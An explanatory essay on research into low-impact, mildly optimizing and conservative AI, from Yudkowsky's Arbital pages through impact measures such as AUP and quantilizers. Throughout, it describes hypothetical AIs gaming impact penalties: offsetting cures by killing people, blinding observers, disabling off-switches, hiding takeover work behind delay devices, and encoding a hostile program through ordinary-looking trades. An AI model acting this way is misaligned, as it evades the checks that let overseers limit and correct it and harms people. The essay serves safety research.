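# Arbital's articles on low impact, mild optimization and conservatism

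## The Arbital pages on limited tasks, and the low-impact problem

Low impact, mild optimization and conservatism are three open problems in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described them in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, a website he and the programmer Alexei Andreev started in January 2015 and intended as a better kind of Wikipedia. All three problems come from wanting a very capable AI to do one limited job and little else.

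Yudkowsky's page on safe impact measures dates from December 2015, and his list of open problems, which includes low impact, mild optimization and conservatism, dates from March 2016. Arbital never found many users. Andreev (2018) recalled in *Arbital postmortem* that even Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI took many months to start using it. The project ended in 2017. On 20 February 2025, RobertM, a developer at the discussion forum LessWrong, and three colleagues announced that they had moved Arbital's public pages there.

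A Task AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI of general ability that carries out limited tasks set by its users and has no open-ended goals of its own. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky contrasts it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a Sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A Task AGI can ask its users when something is unclear, and it needs only as much power as the task demands. Describing a safe cure for cancer may also be easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky described the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

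Yudkowsky's stock example is a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) pointed out that an AI might paint everything pink to avoid missing anything that could count as a car, or build nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. Capping the score does not help much. Suppose the AI earns 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can never be quite certain of success, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with a 0.999 chance. Yudkowsky explains in LessWrong's *Mild optimization* that an agent that maximizes its expected score therefore always has a reason to use more matter and energy to reduce the remaining chance of failure.

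A low-impact agent would paint the car pink and try to change little else. A mildly optimizing agent would paint the car well enough and then stop, without searching for extreme ways to raise its score. A conservative agent would stay close to examples people had approved, so both the painted car and the method of painting it would be familiar.

### Why "big" might be easier than "bad"

An AI causes harm when it changes something people care about for the worse. Yudkowsky expected attempts to teach an AI what people care about to go wrong, because the answer depends on the whole of human values, which are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. A list of forbidden changes would also cover only what its makers thought of, so it could miss things the AI later gains the ability to affect.

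Arbital's *Low impact* proposes an agent that is meant to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of every kind, so that nobody has to list the disastrous ones. Yudkowsky's example is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. An agent that preferred to fill the cauldron with as little effect on everything else as possible would not need to be taught that floods are bad.

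This requires an impact measure, a rule that assigns a number to how much a plan changes the world, so that the designers can penalize that number. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky hoped to use the fact that the impact on everything people care about cannot exceed the total impact. If total impact is simple to define and the AI keeps it small, the impact on what people care about also stays small, and nobody has to define what that includes. He added a thought experiment in which aliens with very different minds work on the same problem and probably come up with a measure that humans would also accept as safe. The thought experiment is suggestive, but it assumes that humans and aliens would agree on the scale at which changes start to count, which might not be true of aliens who cared about the arrangement of single molecules.

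The measure has to meet two competing demands. It must count every change that could matter, leaving no edge case in which an AI could destroy a great deal at a low measured impact. Yudkowsky wanted this to hold even for an AI that suddenly gained perfect control of every particle in the universe. The measure also must not classify so many changes as high impact that no plan counts as low impact.

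A good measure of impact would also help people stop an AI. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes the problem of defining a goal that makes an AI switch itself off harmlessly, without first building a second machine to make sure it stays off. LessWrong's *Abortable plans* describes the problem of getting an AI to plan so that people can call off a half-finished job with little lasting effect, for instance by giving every nanomachine, including copies, a quiet self-destruct mechanism.

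### Measuring the distance from doing nothing

The simplest impact measure counts the variables that a plan affects. It fails because every act affects everything. Even a twitch of the thumb has a faint gravitational effect on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Yudkowsky calculated that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it at roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. The measure counts every affected variable, however small the effect, so every way of painting the car gets the same maximal penalty. Subtracting the same number from every plan doesn't change their ranking, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty.

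This could stay hidden for a long time. An AI in training may have a crude picture of the world in which most of its actions affect only a few things, so the count works as intended and the AI passes its tests. Later it learns more physics and realizes that every action affects everything. The penalty then stops making any difference, possibly when the AI is already too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Several of the failures described on Arbital follow this pattern, in which greater intelligence removes a protection that seemed to work in testing.

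A better idea is to ask how far things move. The designers first choose a null action, written π₀, which is the policy that stands for the AI doing nothing. The result of the null action serves as the baseline, the course of events with which they compare the results of any other plan πₖ. The penalty for πₖ is then proportional to

E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖ ],

the expected distance between the outcome *o* of doing nothing and the outcome of the plan. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University was working on the same problem, and the paper he wrote with Benjamin Levinstein, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), has a convenient formula for the agent's whole score:

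U = u − μR.

Here *u* is the value of the task, *R* is the impact, measured against a world where nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ is the weight on impact. Armstrong and Levinstein bound *u* but not *R*, so that a large enough impact would outweigh any success at the task.

Most of the difficulty is now in defining "distance". If the designers define it as the movement of atoms, and the AI then concludes that there are only quarks and no atoms, the measure returns zero for everything. Yudkowsky therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, a language for describing possible worlds in which every model comes with a sensible distance between outcomes, whether the model describes quarks, quantum fields or moves on a chessboard. He included the chessboard so that researchers could observe the penalty in early, simple systems. He remarked that such a language already sounded far from trivial,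 and he did not offer one. The failures that follow arise even if such a language exists.

### How the distance penalty goes wrong

Weather is chaotic, so a difference as small as a butterfly's wingbeat can lead to a hurricane a year later. If the Earth contains even one chaotic process, a single sneeze eventually moves an enormous number of atoms a long way. The distance for every plan is then close to the maximum, and the penalty again fails to distinguish careful plans from reckless ones. It also fails to deter deliberate harm. The air molecules will all end up somewhere else whatever the AI does, so steering them into a hurricane over a chosen region adds almost nothing to the penalty.

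One could count only the effects that the AI foresees, so the steered hurricane would count and the accidental one would not. Armstrong had made some early suggestions like this. Yudkowsky was uneasy about rewarding ignorance, and asked whether the AI could then release poison as long as it did not know who would get hurt. This worry is fair for a measure that tracks only particular people, but it has less force against one that also tracks totals, because an AI can foresee that about a hundred people will fall ill without knowing which hundred.

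A penalty can also be so strong that the AI attends to nothing else. Yudkowsky describes objecting to a proposed penalty of the form X/Y because Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable universe. An agent with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties. In general, as scenarios get more extreme, the penalty must not grow faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose each more extreme scenario is ten times less likely than the last and carries a hundred times the penalty. Each then adds ten times as much to the expected penalty as the one before, so the total has no limit and the AI never gets around to painting the car. An AI too limited to imagine such scenarios would show no sign of the problem.

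An AI that loses points whenever the world departs from what would have happened without it also has a reason to force the world to stay on that course. It might edit its programmers so that they behave exactly as they would have if it had taken the null action. It might spread across galaxies to keep all matter outside human bodies near its expected state, or set up a weather-control system on its first task so that its later tasks no longer disturb the weather. Spreading machines across galaxies also changes the world, so whether such a plan lowers the measured impact depends on how the measure weighs the machines against the changes they prevent. But nobody knows in advance where the minimum of an untested formula lies, and a low-impact agent searches for that minimum as hard as it can. This is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for also wanting mild optimization, because an agent that settles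 for a fairly low impact is less likely to find the flaw in the measure.

Armstrong noticed a problem that can arise without exotic technology. Two AIs share a task, and either will do all of it if the other drops out. Each compares its plan with the null action. If it did nothing, the other would still paint the cars, so it concludes that its own plan changes almost nothing. Because both reason this way, together they can have a very large impact for almost no penalty. A single AI could create the same situation by building a backup during one task, which would lower its penalty from the next task onwards. The designers might respond by counting the backup's effect on later tasks as part of the AI's impact. But the AI would then be minimizing impact across tasks, which would give it a motive to tame the weather now or to persuade its programmers to give it less disruptive work.

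The backup case raises the question of what a low-impact AI would build. One would want its low impact to be reflectively stable. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to rewrite itself or construct a successor, it would only produce something that thinks the same way in that respect. An AI that values only paperclips is stable in this sense, since it would only build other machines that value paperclips. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score passes a fixed threshold, is not stable, because building a ruthless maximizer may well pass the threshold. Apart from Armstrong's two AIs, Yudkowsky saw no obvious trouble for low impact here as long as the penalty is part of the agent's goal, because the agent would then count the damage done by a careless helper against its own plan. He was more worried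 about designs that get low impact from the way the agent searches for plans, because the agent might have no reason to give its helpers the same habits.

### Cancelling the point of the task

The failure that gave Yudkowsky the most trouble is offsetting, in which an AI cancels the wanted consequences of its task to lower its measured impact. For example, an AI that cures cancer lowers the world's death rate below the baseline, and it can remove that difference by killing a corresponding number of people.

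Invented numbers can illustrate the pink-car example. Suppose the finished task is worth 1, and each unit of distance subtracts 0.05 from the score. Ordinary painting has a distance of 10, partly because of the paint and partly because people notice their cars, talk about them and behave a little differently. It scores 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Painting the cars while stopping people from noticing has a distance of only 6, and scores 1 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.7. Doing nothing scores 0. The AI therefore paints the cars and interferes with people's eyesight or brains.

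Concealment scores higher than ordinary painting at any positive penalty weight. If the penalty is *w* per unit of distance, the gap is 4*w*, so a heavier penalty widens it. Once *w* passes 0.1, ordinary painting is worse than doing nothing, while concealment is still better than doing nothing until *w* reaches about 0.17.

Yudkowsky hoped that people would use a Task AGI for a "pivotal act", one that greatly improves humanity's long-run prospects, for example by making it less likely that another AI destroys everything. Success would change the future of many galaxies, so a plain distance penalty would push the AI to carry out the act in a way that probably fails, or to bring the danger back afterwards. He imagined it releasing randomly designed hostile AIs to restore the original odds of disaster.

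The natural fix is to stop penalizing effects that follow from the finished task. In the example, suppose the 4 units that concealment avoided all came from people noticing their cars. With those exempt, ordinary painting is penalized for only 6 units and scores 0.7, so concealment no longer raises the score. But suppose the AI could also use a pink paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, which is slightly tidier to apply and has a distance of 5 by the time the cars are pink. This option scores 0.75. The machines then keep multiplying and consume the biosphere, but this also follows from the cars having been painted, so it isn't penalized.

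People can easily tell the two cases apart, because noticing a pink car is fine and losing the biosphere is terrible. But that is a judgement about good and bad, and the appeal of low impact was that the AI would not need to make one. Yudkowsky considered a more neutral test, which would exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common. Most ways of painting a car lead to people noticing it, and very few lead to runaway machines. He doubted that anyone could define "most ways" rigorously. He also objected that an AI shutting down a nuclear power station should do its best to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting it down would release some.

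He ended up with a set of cases that a satisfactory measure would have to sort correctly. Hospitals losing income because cancer is gone should count as a small side effect, and so should a lower chance that a hostile AI takes the galaxies. A radioactive leak from the power station should count as a large one. This is a problem for the original hope, because the fate of the galaxies is physically by far the biggest of the three, so size alone would put them in the wrong order. Yudkowsky concluded that sorting such cases without bringing in values seemed difficult but might still be possible. Saying it might be possible looks optimistic, given that his own neutral test had just run into trouble.

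### Using the measure to decide what to ask

A measure that identifies the size of consequences, but not whether they are good or bad, could still be useful if people made that judgment. A given task may have only a few large consequences that the users want. They could approve these by hand, for instance that people feel healthier after the cure and that a larger population uses more resources, and have the AI minimize the rest. Or the AI could list the expected effects of its plan in order of size and show its operators the largest before it acts.

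This loosens the requirement on the measure, but the list must still include every effect that people would call large. The chaos problem also returns, because a measure that rates every plan's effect on the weather as enormous would fill the list with weather effects. If a consequence carries no penalty once the operators approve it, an AI that plans over several tasks also has a motive to influence them into giving approvals, including mistaken ones. Yudkowsky noted that designers would have to remove that motive somehow.

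He saw two ways the problem might eventually be solved. Someone might find a definition of low impact that survived a few years of determined attempts to find flaws in it. Or engineers might train an AI to make low-impact plans without ever writing down a definition, which he found much more nerve-racking. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the page now at LessWrong's *Low impact*, thought learning was far more promising than a measure specified by hand.

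## Later attempts to measure impact

Christiano proposed instead an agent that predicts whether people would object to a change, and avoids the change if they would. In the comments on Arbital's page, he imagined an agent too limited to learn which changes are important to people but able to learn which ones are big. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner predicts people's objections at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important. It should therefore do at least as well as an agent whose designers had taught it a measure of impact. He added that learning had a better track record than working things out by hand, and he doubted that low impact had a clean definition.

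Yudkowsky replied that people could not check everything such an agent flagged. He imagined ten checkers who could each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in all. If the agent ranked the catastrophic step 1,000th on its list of worrying changes, nobody would look at it. He also feared that a rule learned from labelled examples would fail in some odd case once the AI had new options, just as the right pattern of static can fool a neural network. If people understood the rule, they would have more reason to trust it with those options.

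Christiano's argument works for average accuracy on the kinds of change the learner has seen. It is weaker for a plan that a clever AI selects because the predictor rates it harmless. Christiano recognized this, and said the change he had in mind was from weak agents with dumb plans to smarter agents with cleverer ones. But most researchers who worked on low impact over the next few years tried to write down a measure.

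### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong had been working on "reduced impact" since 2012. In the design that Armstrong and Levinstein later published, the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire that passes through an unstable gas. The gas has a tiny chance of blocking the signal, so the AI can assign ordinary probabilities to what happens if it stays off. It describes each possible world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X means that the AI is on and V is one combination of values, a possible penalty is

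R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | not X) |,

the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination.

This helps with two of the failures described on Arbital. The quantities don't need deep definitions. The stock exchange figures, for example, can be whatever comes down a particular wire, so less depends on the AI's theory of physics. Chaos is also less of a problem. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and so swings a close election. The AI could not have foreseen this, so its choice barely changes the probabilities it works with.

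The formula still needs repair, because it penalizes only the largest change in any single probability and can miss an effect spread over many combinations. Suppose 100 quantities behave like independent coin tosses, so that each combination has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An AI that forces one coin to land heads doubles the probability of half the combinations and reduces the rest to zero. No single probability changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the penalty is practically nil. Adding up all the changes would instead give a penalty of 1, which is not negligible. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as an example.

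Yudkowsky objected that, under Armstrong's early proposals, an AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto its expected course. Another commenter answered that if success is worth at most 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI will never accept an expected penalty above 1. The designers then need a measure that assigns planet-wide nanotechnology a penalty above 1 and some useful plan a penalty below 1. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an AI that answers a question and foresees that the answer will make someone sneeze, which will prevent a hurricane in Florida. The AI then destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. An AI could hardly ever predict the weather from a sneeze, but it could often predict that a useful answer will lead to a new technology. A measure that compares probabilities therefore helps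 with side effects the AI can't predict, but it still gives the AI a reason to cancel the foreseeable benefits of its work.

Armstrong and Levinstein looked for ways that a low-impact AI could still have wanted effects. In one, two AIs each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving the right answer has little impact. In fact both AIs are on, and the laser hits. This method works only while neither AI can observe the other, so it can't be used for robots that move around and notice things.

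### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured what an agent can still do. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state of the world in which the vase is whole. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with every step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With N possible states, the penalty is the average loss:

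d = (1/N) × Σ max( reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0 ).

Older methods measured only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent all change, including change that people cause. An AI with this incentive could try to hold the whole world in place. The same problem appeared on a small scale in a test on a grid with a conveyor belt, where the agent took a dish of sushi off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

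Measuring impact against a world in which the agent never acted removes that motive but brings back offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The agent collected the reward, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have if the agent had done nothing.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) addressed this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, which then becomes part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this "stepwise" baseline that also accounts for delayed effects, so that an agent is penalized for putting a vase on a moving belt even though the vase breaks later. With this baseline, relative reachability produced the intended behaviour in the sushi and vase tests and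 in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

The stepwise baseline also discourages an AI from curing cancer and then killing people to restore the old death rate, because killing the patients once they are well counts as a new impact. It does not discourage a cure designed from the start to kill the patients years later, since the long-run results of that cure are closer to the results of doing nothing than those of a genuine cure are. Computing the measure exactly also requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical outside very small worlds.

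### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues used goals where Krakovna and colleagues had used states. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task or even random. For each goal *i*, Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action *a* and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's score for an action is

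R_AUP(a) = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅),

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight on the penalty.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot earns a reward of 1 for painting a car, λ is 1, and the two auxiliary goals are keeping the floor clean and stacking boxes. If the robot does nothing now, it could later earn 10 on either goal, so the divisor is 10 + 10 = 20.

| Action | Clean floor | Stacked boxes | Total change | Score |
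|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint carefully | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 |
| Paint fast and spill | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1 − 8/20 = 0.60 |
| Seize the building's machines, then paint | 16 | 18 | 14 | 1 − 14/20 = 0.30 |

Nobody told the robot that spills are bad or that it shouldn't seize machines, but spilling things and seizing machines both change how well it could pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals would also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Measuring impact this way doesn't require defining a distance between worlds.

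AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that people are about to switch off can achieve almost nothing if it does nothing, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Each trial used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead behaved well on all five grids. A version that compared only single steps disabled its off-switch, because waiting one more step would not yet have led to shutdown. Relative reachability failed the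 off-switch and vase tests, but Turner and colleagues had tested it with a baseline in which the agent had never acted and a penalty only on losses. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains, so the results are better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary goals.

### A larger test

These grids had a few dozen states each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used SafeLife, a video game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Side effects were disturbances to green patterns, which did not affect the rewards. The researchers scored them by comparing the final green cells with those that would have been there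 without the agent.

The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how its actions affected the amount of this reward it could get, and only then trained on the task with the penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained agents without a penalty using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. They also trained one agent whose auxiliary goal was made without the compression network, and another that was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table compares AUP with unpenalized PPO.

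| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Make grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Make grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The agent penalized for every changed cell had fewer side effects than AUP on the two middle tasks, but it received less reward. On the last task, where the world kept changing by itself, it usually received none. AUP's results also varied with the setup. In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP had just over half as many side effects as PPO. With eight auxiliary goals instead of one, its average reward fell from 30.9 to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped on the small grids.

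SafeLife shows that a general penalty can reduce damage that nobody described to the agent. But the agents tested were far too simple to look for flaws in the penalty, and most of the failures described on Arbital occur only when an agent looks for them.

### Ways around the penalty

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), an earlier and more ambitious account of AUP, listed several such flaws. An agent might build a device that controls what it observes, so that its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal seems unchanged while it pursues the main goal freely. It might delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. It might also hide its work so that nobody reacts, like the AI that paints the cars and stops people from noticing.

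One reader found a way for an agent to avoid AUP's penalty while gradually gaining power. Suppose the agent could seize control of everything with 100 steps of work, after which it could achieve almost any goal. AUP would normally penalize each step because it brings every auxiliary goal closer. To avoid this, the agent first builds a device that adds one step of delay whenever the agent works on the takeover. After each step, control is as far away as if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty is zero. When the work is finished, the agent only has to wait out the accumulated delay to take control.

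As a fix, Turner proposed also penalizing any action that does not bring the main goal closer than doing nothing would. This catches the delay device, because a step that brings control no closer doesn't advance the main goal either. Turner thought the rule might be too strict and had no proof that it stopped every trick.

An agent might also get a second agent to do the damage. Turner answered that building a high-impact successor is about as impactful as being one, and that AUP penalizes it accordingly. This is right if the successor's work changes what the first agent could achieve. But AUP tracks only the first agent's abilities, so a helper that changed the world without changing those abilities would add nothing to the penalty.

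Arbital's articles included the requirement that a measure hold even for an AI with perfect control of every particle. Turner showed that the 2018 version of his measure meets this requirement, because such an AI could undo anything, so its unit of impact would be zero and the rules would forbid it to act. He called the result trivial, and it has little bearing on an AI that is merely very powerful.

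### Good changes and bad ones

None of these measures separates welcome effects from unwelcome ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight on the penalty doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if the weight is heavy and still prefers the poisonous process if it is lighter.

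The same difficulty affects the large benefits that Yudkowsky wanted from a Task AGI. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri (2022) argued that an AI might have to do something drastic, such as melting the world's graphics processors, to stop a hostile AI. Relative reachability and AUP would both discourage this. Schimpf and Fluri also examined "future tasks", a later proposal by Krakovna and colleagues that rewards an agent for keeping open the tasks it could have done had it stayed idle. If a hostile AI would have destroyed everything while the agent stayed idle, there are no such tasks, so the extra reward is zero and the agent pursues its original goal without restraint. They did not test this in experiments, but it follows from how the method calculates the reward.

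By 2021 Krakovna herself thought a measure could probably not be both useful and free of human values. On the podcast AXRP, she discussed a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to someone. She suggested building some human preferences into the measure, for example by giving more weight to the options people care about. Designers would then need to learn those preferences, as Christiano had wanted. Krakovna still thought a separate penalty for impact might have an advantage, because people might find it easier to interpret than one reward that combines everything. That would partly meet Yudkowsky's demand for a rule that people can understand.

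### Choosing the baseline and the weight

Doing nothing is not always safe, and a measure that compares every action with inaction does not penalize damage that inaction would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that spills coffee in a car on a winding road and receives no penalty, because the car would have crashed if the agent had done nothing. On AXRP, Krakovna added that outside toy worlds it is often unclear what doing nothing means.

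The stepwise baseline also prevents some offsetting that people would want. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They regarded offsetting as an unsolved problem because the existing baselines either allowed both desirable and undesirable offsetting or prevented both. For the problem of chaos, which neither baseline solves, they recommended Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, but knew of nobody who had turned it into a working method.

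The weight on the penalty is difficult to set even with a good baseline. One could start with a very heavy penalty and reduce it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might take the AI straight from inaction to danger. When Turner and colleagues raised the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 in SafeLife, the side-effect score fell from 2.19 to 0.99, but the reward fell from 30.9 to 12.1. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving. Turner's 2018 version used the impact of making one paperclip as its unit and started with a small impact budget. Abram Demski pointed out that greedy people would be tempted to keep raising the budget.

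An AUP agent also has to learn how its actions affect the auxiliary goals before its penalty is meaningful. In SafeLife this took 1.1 million steps. Schimpf and Fluri objected that an agent can do harm while learning this in the real world, and that if it learns in a simulation instead, the real world may differ from the simulation.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's penalty to agents built on language models. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious default action. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful step and falls slightly after a safe one. For example, if the target is harm in at most 5% of steps, the weight might rise by 0.95 after each harmful step and fall by 0.05 after each safe one,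 so that the changes balance when 5% of steps are harmful. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harmful steps stays at or below the target, provided a high enough weight makes the agent safe. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the measured rates came close to the targets.

This makes the weight easier to choose, but it abandons the goal of measuring impact without judging what is good or bad, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as harm. The weight also rises only after harm has happened, so the method can limit how often an agent causes harm but cannot be relied on to prevent a first catastrophe.

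## Mild optimization and the quantilizer

An impact penalty does not limit how hard an agent works to lower it, so the agent is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure. In LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky wanted to limit that effort. He still wanted a measure without known flaws, and saw this limit as protection against unknown ones. He also wanted to keep the impact penalty, because an agent that isn't trying very hard could still happen on an easy plan that fills galaxies with pink cars.

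### Why a modest goal is not enough

Giving the agent a goal it can fully meet, such as making one car pink, does not make it mild, because it can still use more and more energy to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

A satisficer doesn't have to do this. If its threshold is 0.95, it may simply paint the car. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer the simpler one. Yudkowsky added that a satisficer could end up maximizing even without building a maximizer, because at many points in its planning it could take the top-ranked option as easily as a random good one. Even a thermostat forces part of the world into a particular state, so it is hard to say which devices would count as extra optimization.

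### Picking at random from the best

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to actions that the designers consider reasonably safe, such as what a person would do. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%. With *q* = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

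Arbital describes a slightly different agent, which ranks outcomes instead of actions and judges how probable they are relative to a null action. This agent needs a forecast of the world and, like the impact measures, a definition of doing nothing, whereas Taylor's version needs a model of what people do.

Taylor's guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let p(a) be the base probability of action *a* and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the distribution and scales up the rest, so

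P(a) ≤ p(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm from the action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause, whether or not the designers know what the harms are. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, this limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

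Suppose 1 action in 10,000 in the base distribution is catastrophic. A top-1% quantilizer takes such an action with a probability of at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1 in 100, even if the catastrophic actions have the highest scores, in which case a maximizer would always take one. But if the designers lower *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001 to get better results, the limit rises to 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

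Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same limit. Suppose the designers know only that harm is never negative, and want expected harm to stay within 1/*q* times the base level whichever actions turn out to be harmful. Their rule can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, because all the harm might come from that one action. The best rule gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this cap allows until none is left, which is what a quantilizer does. Yudkowsky described the same idea as planning against an adversary who can make improbable outcomes arbitrarily bad. Designers who know more about where the harm lies could do better than the quantilizer.

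### Many choices in a row

The guarantee covers only one choice. If an agent makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1, each can be ten times as likely as before, so a particular sequence of ten can be 10¹⁰ times as likely. For a disastrous sequence with a base probability of one in a billion, the formula gives an upper limit of 10, which is no constraint because probabilities can't exceed 1.

Taylor imagined a stock-trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. Every trade looks ordinary, but together they could encode a hostile AI. If buying and selling are equally likely in the base distribution, the trading AI can determine the whole program by only doubling the probability of each trade it chooses.

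The designers could treat the whole series as one action and quantilize once. For ten choices made separately, keeping the overall factor at 10 would mean picking from about the top 79% each time, which is barely different from copying people. Ranking complete plans allows stronger optimization for the same overall factor, but there are vastly more plans than single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for a standard model of step-by-step decisions, but it assumes that the harm at each step is independent of the harm at other steps. The stock-trading example breaks that assumption because all the harm comes from the combination of steps.

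### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

Yudkowsky thought the quantilizer was progress because it is not indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer. According to MIRI, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. If people would do it 1 time in 10,000, a top-1% quantilizer does it at most 1 time in 100.

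This protection depends entirely on building a maximizer being rare in the base distribution. A maximizer would be very good at the task, so building one probably ranks near the top. If building one makes up 1% of the base distribution, a top-1% quantilizer might do it every time. A distribution based on the work of AI engineers could easily have this problem, and Yudkowsky remarked that a sufficiently clever human eventually gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. The quantilizer also has no particular preference for successors that quantilize. It is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, but it is not fully reflectively stable, which would require that it never build one.

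### Objections to quantilizers

The guarantee's value depends on the base distribution. Human behaviour is the obvious choice, but MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Leaving home five minutes late might start or prevent a war a century later, and a superintelligence might be able to tell which. Ordinary behaviour would then carry large expected harms, offset by equally large benefits. A quantilizer could multiply those harms without keeping the benefits, because its guarantee covers only the harms.

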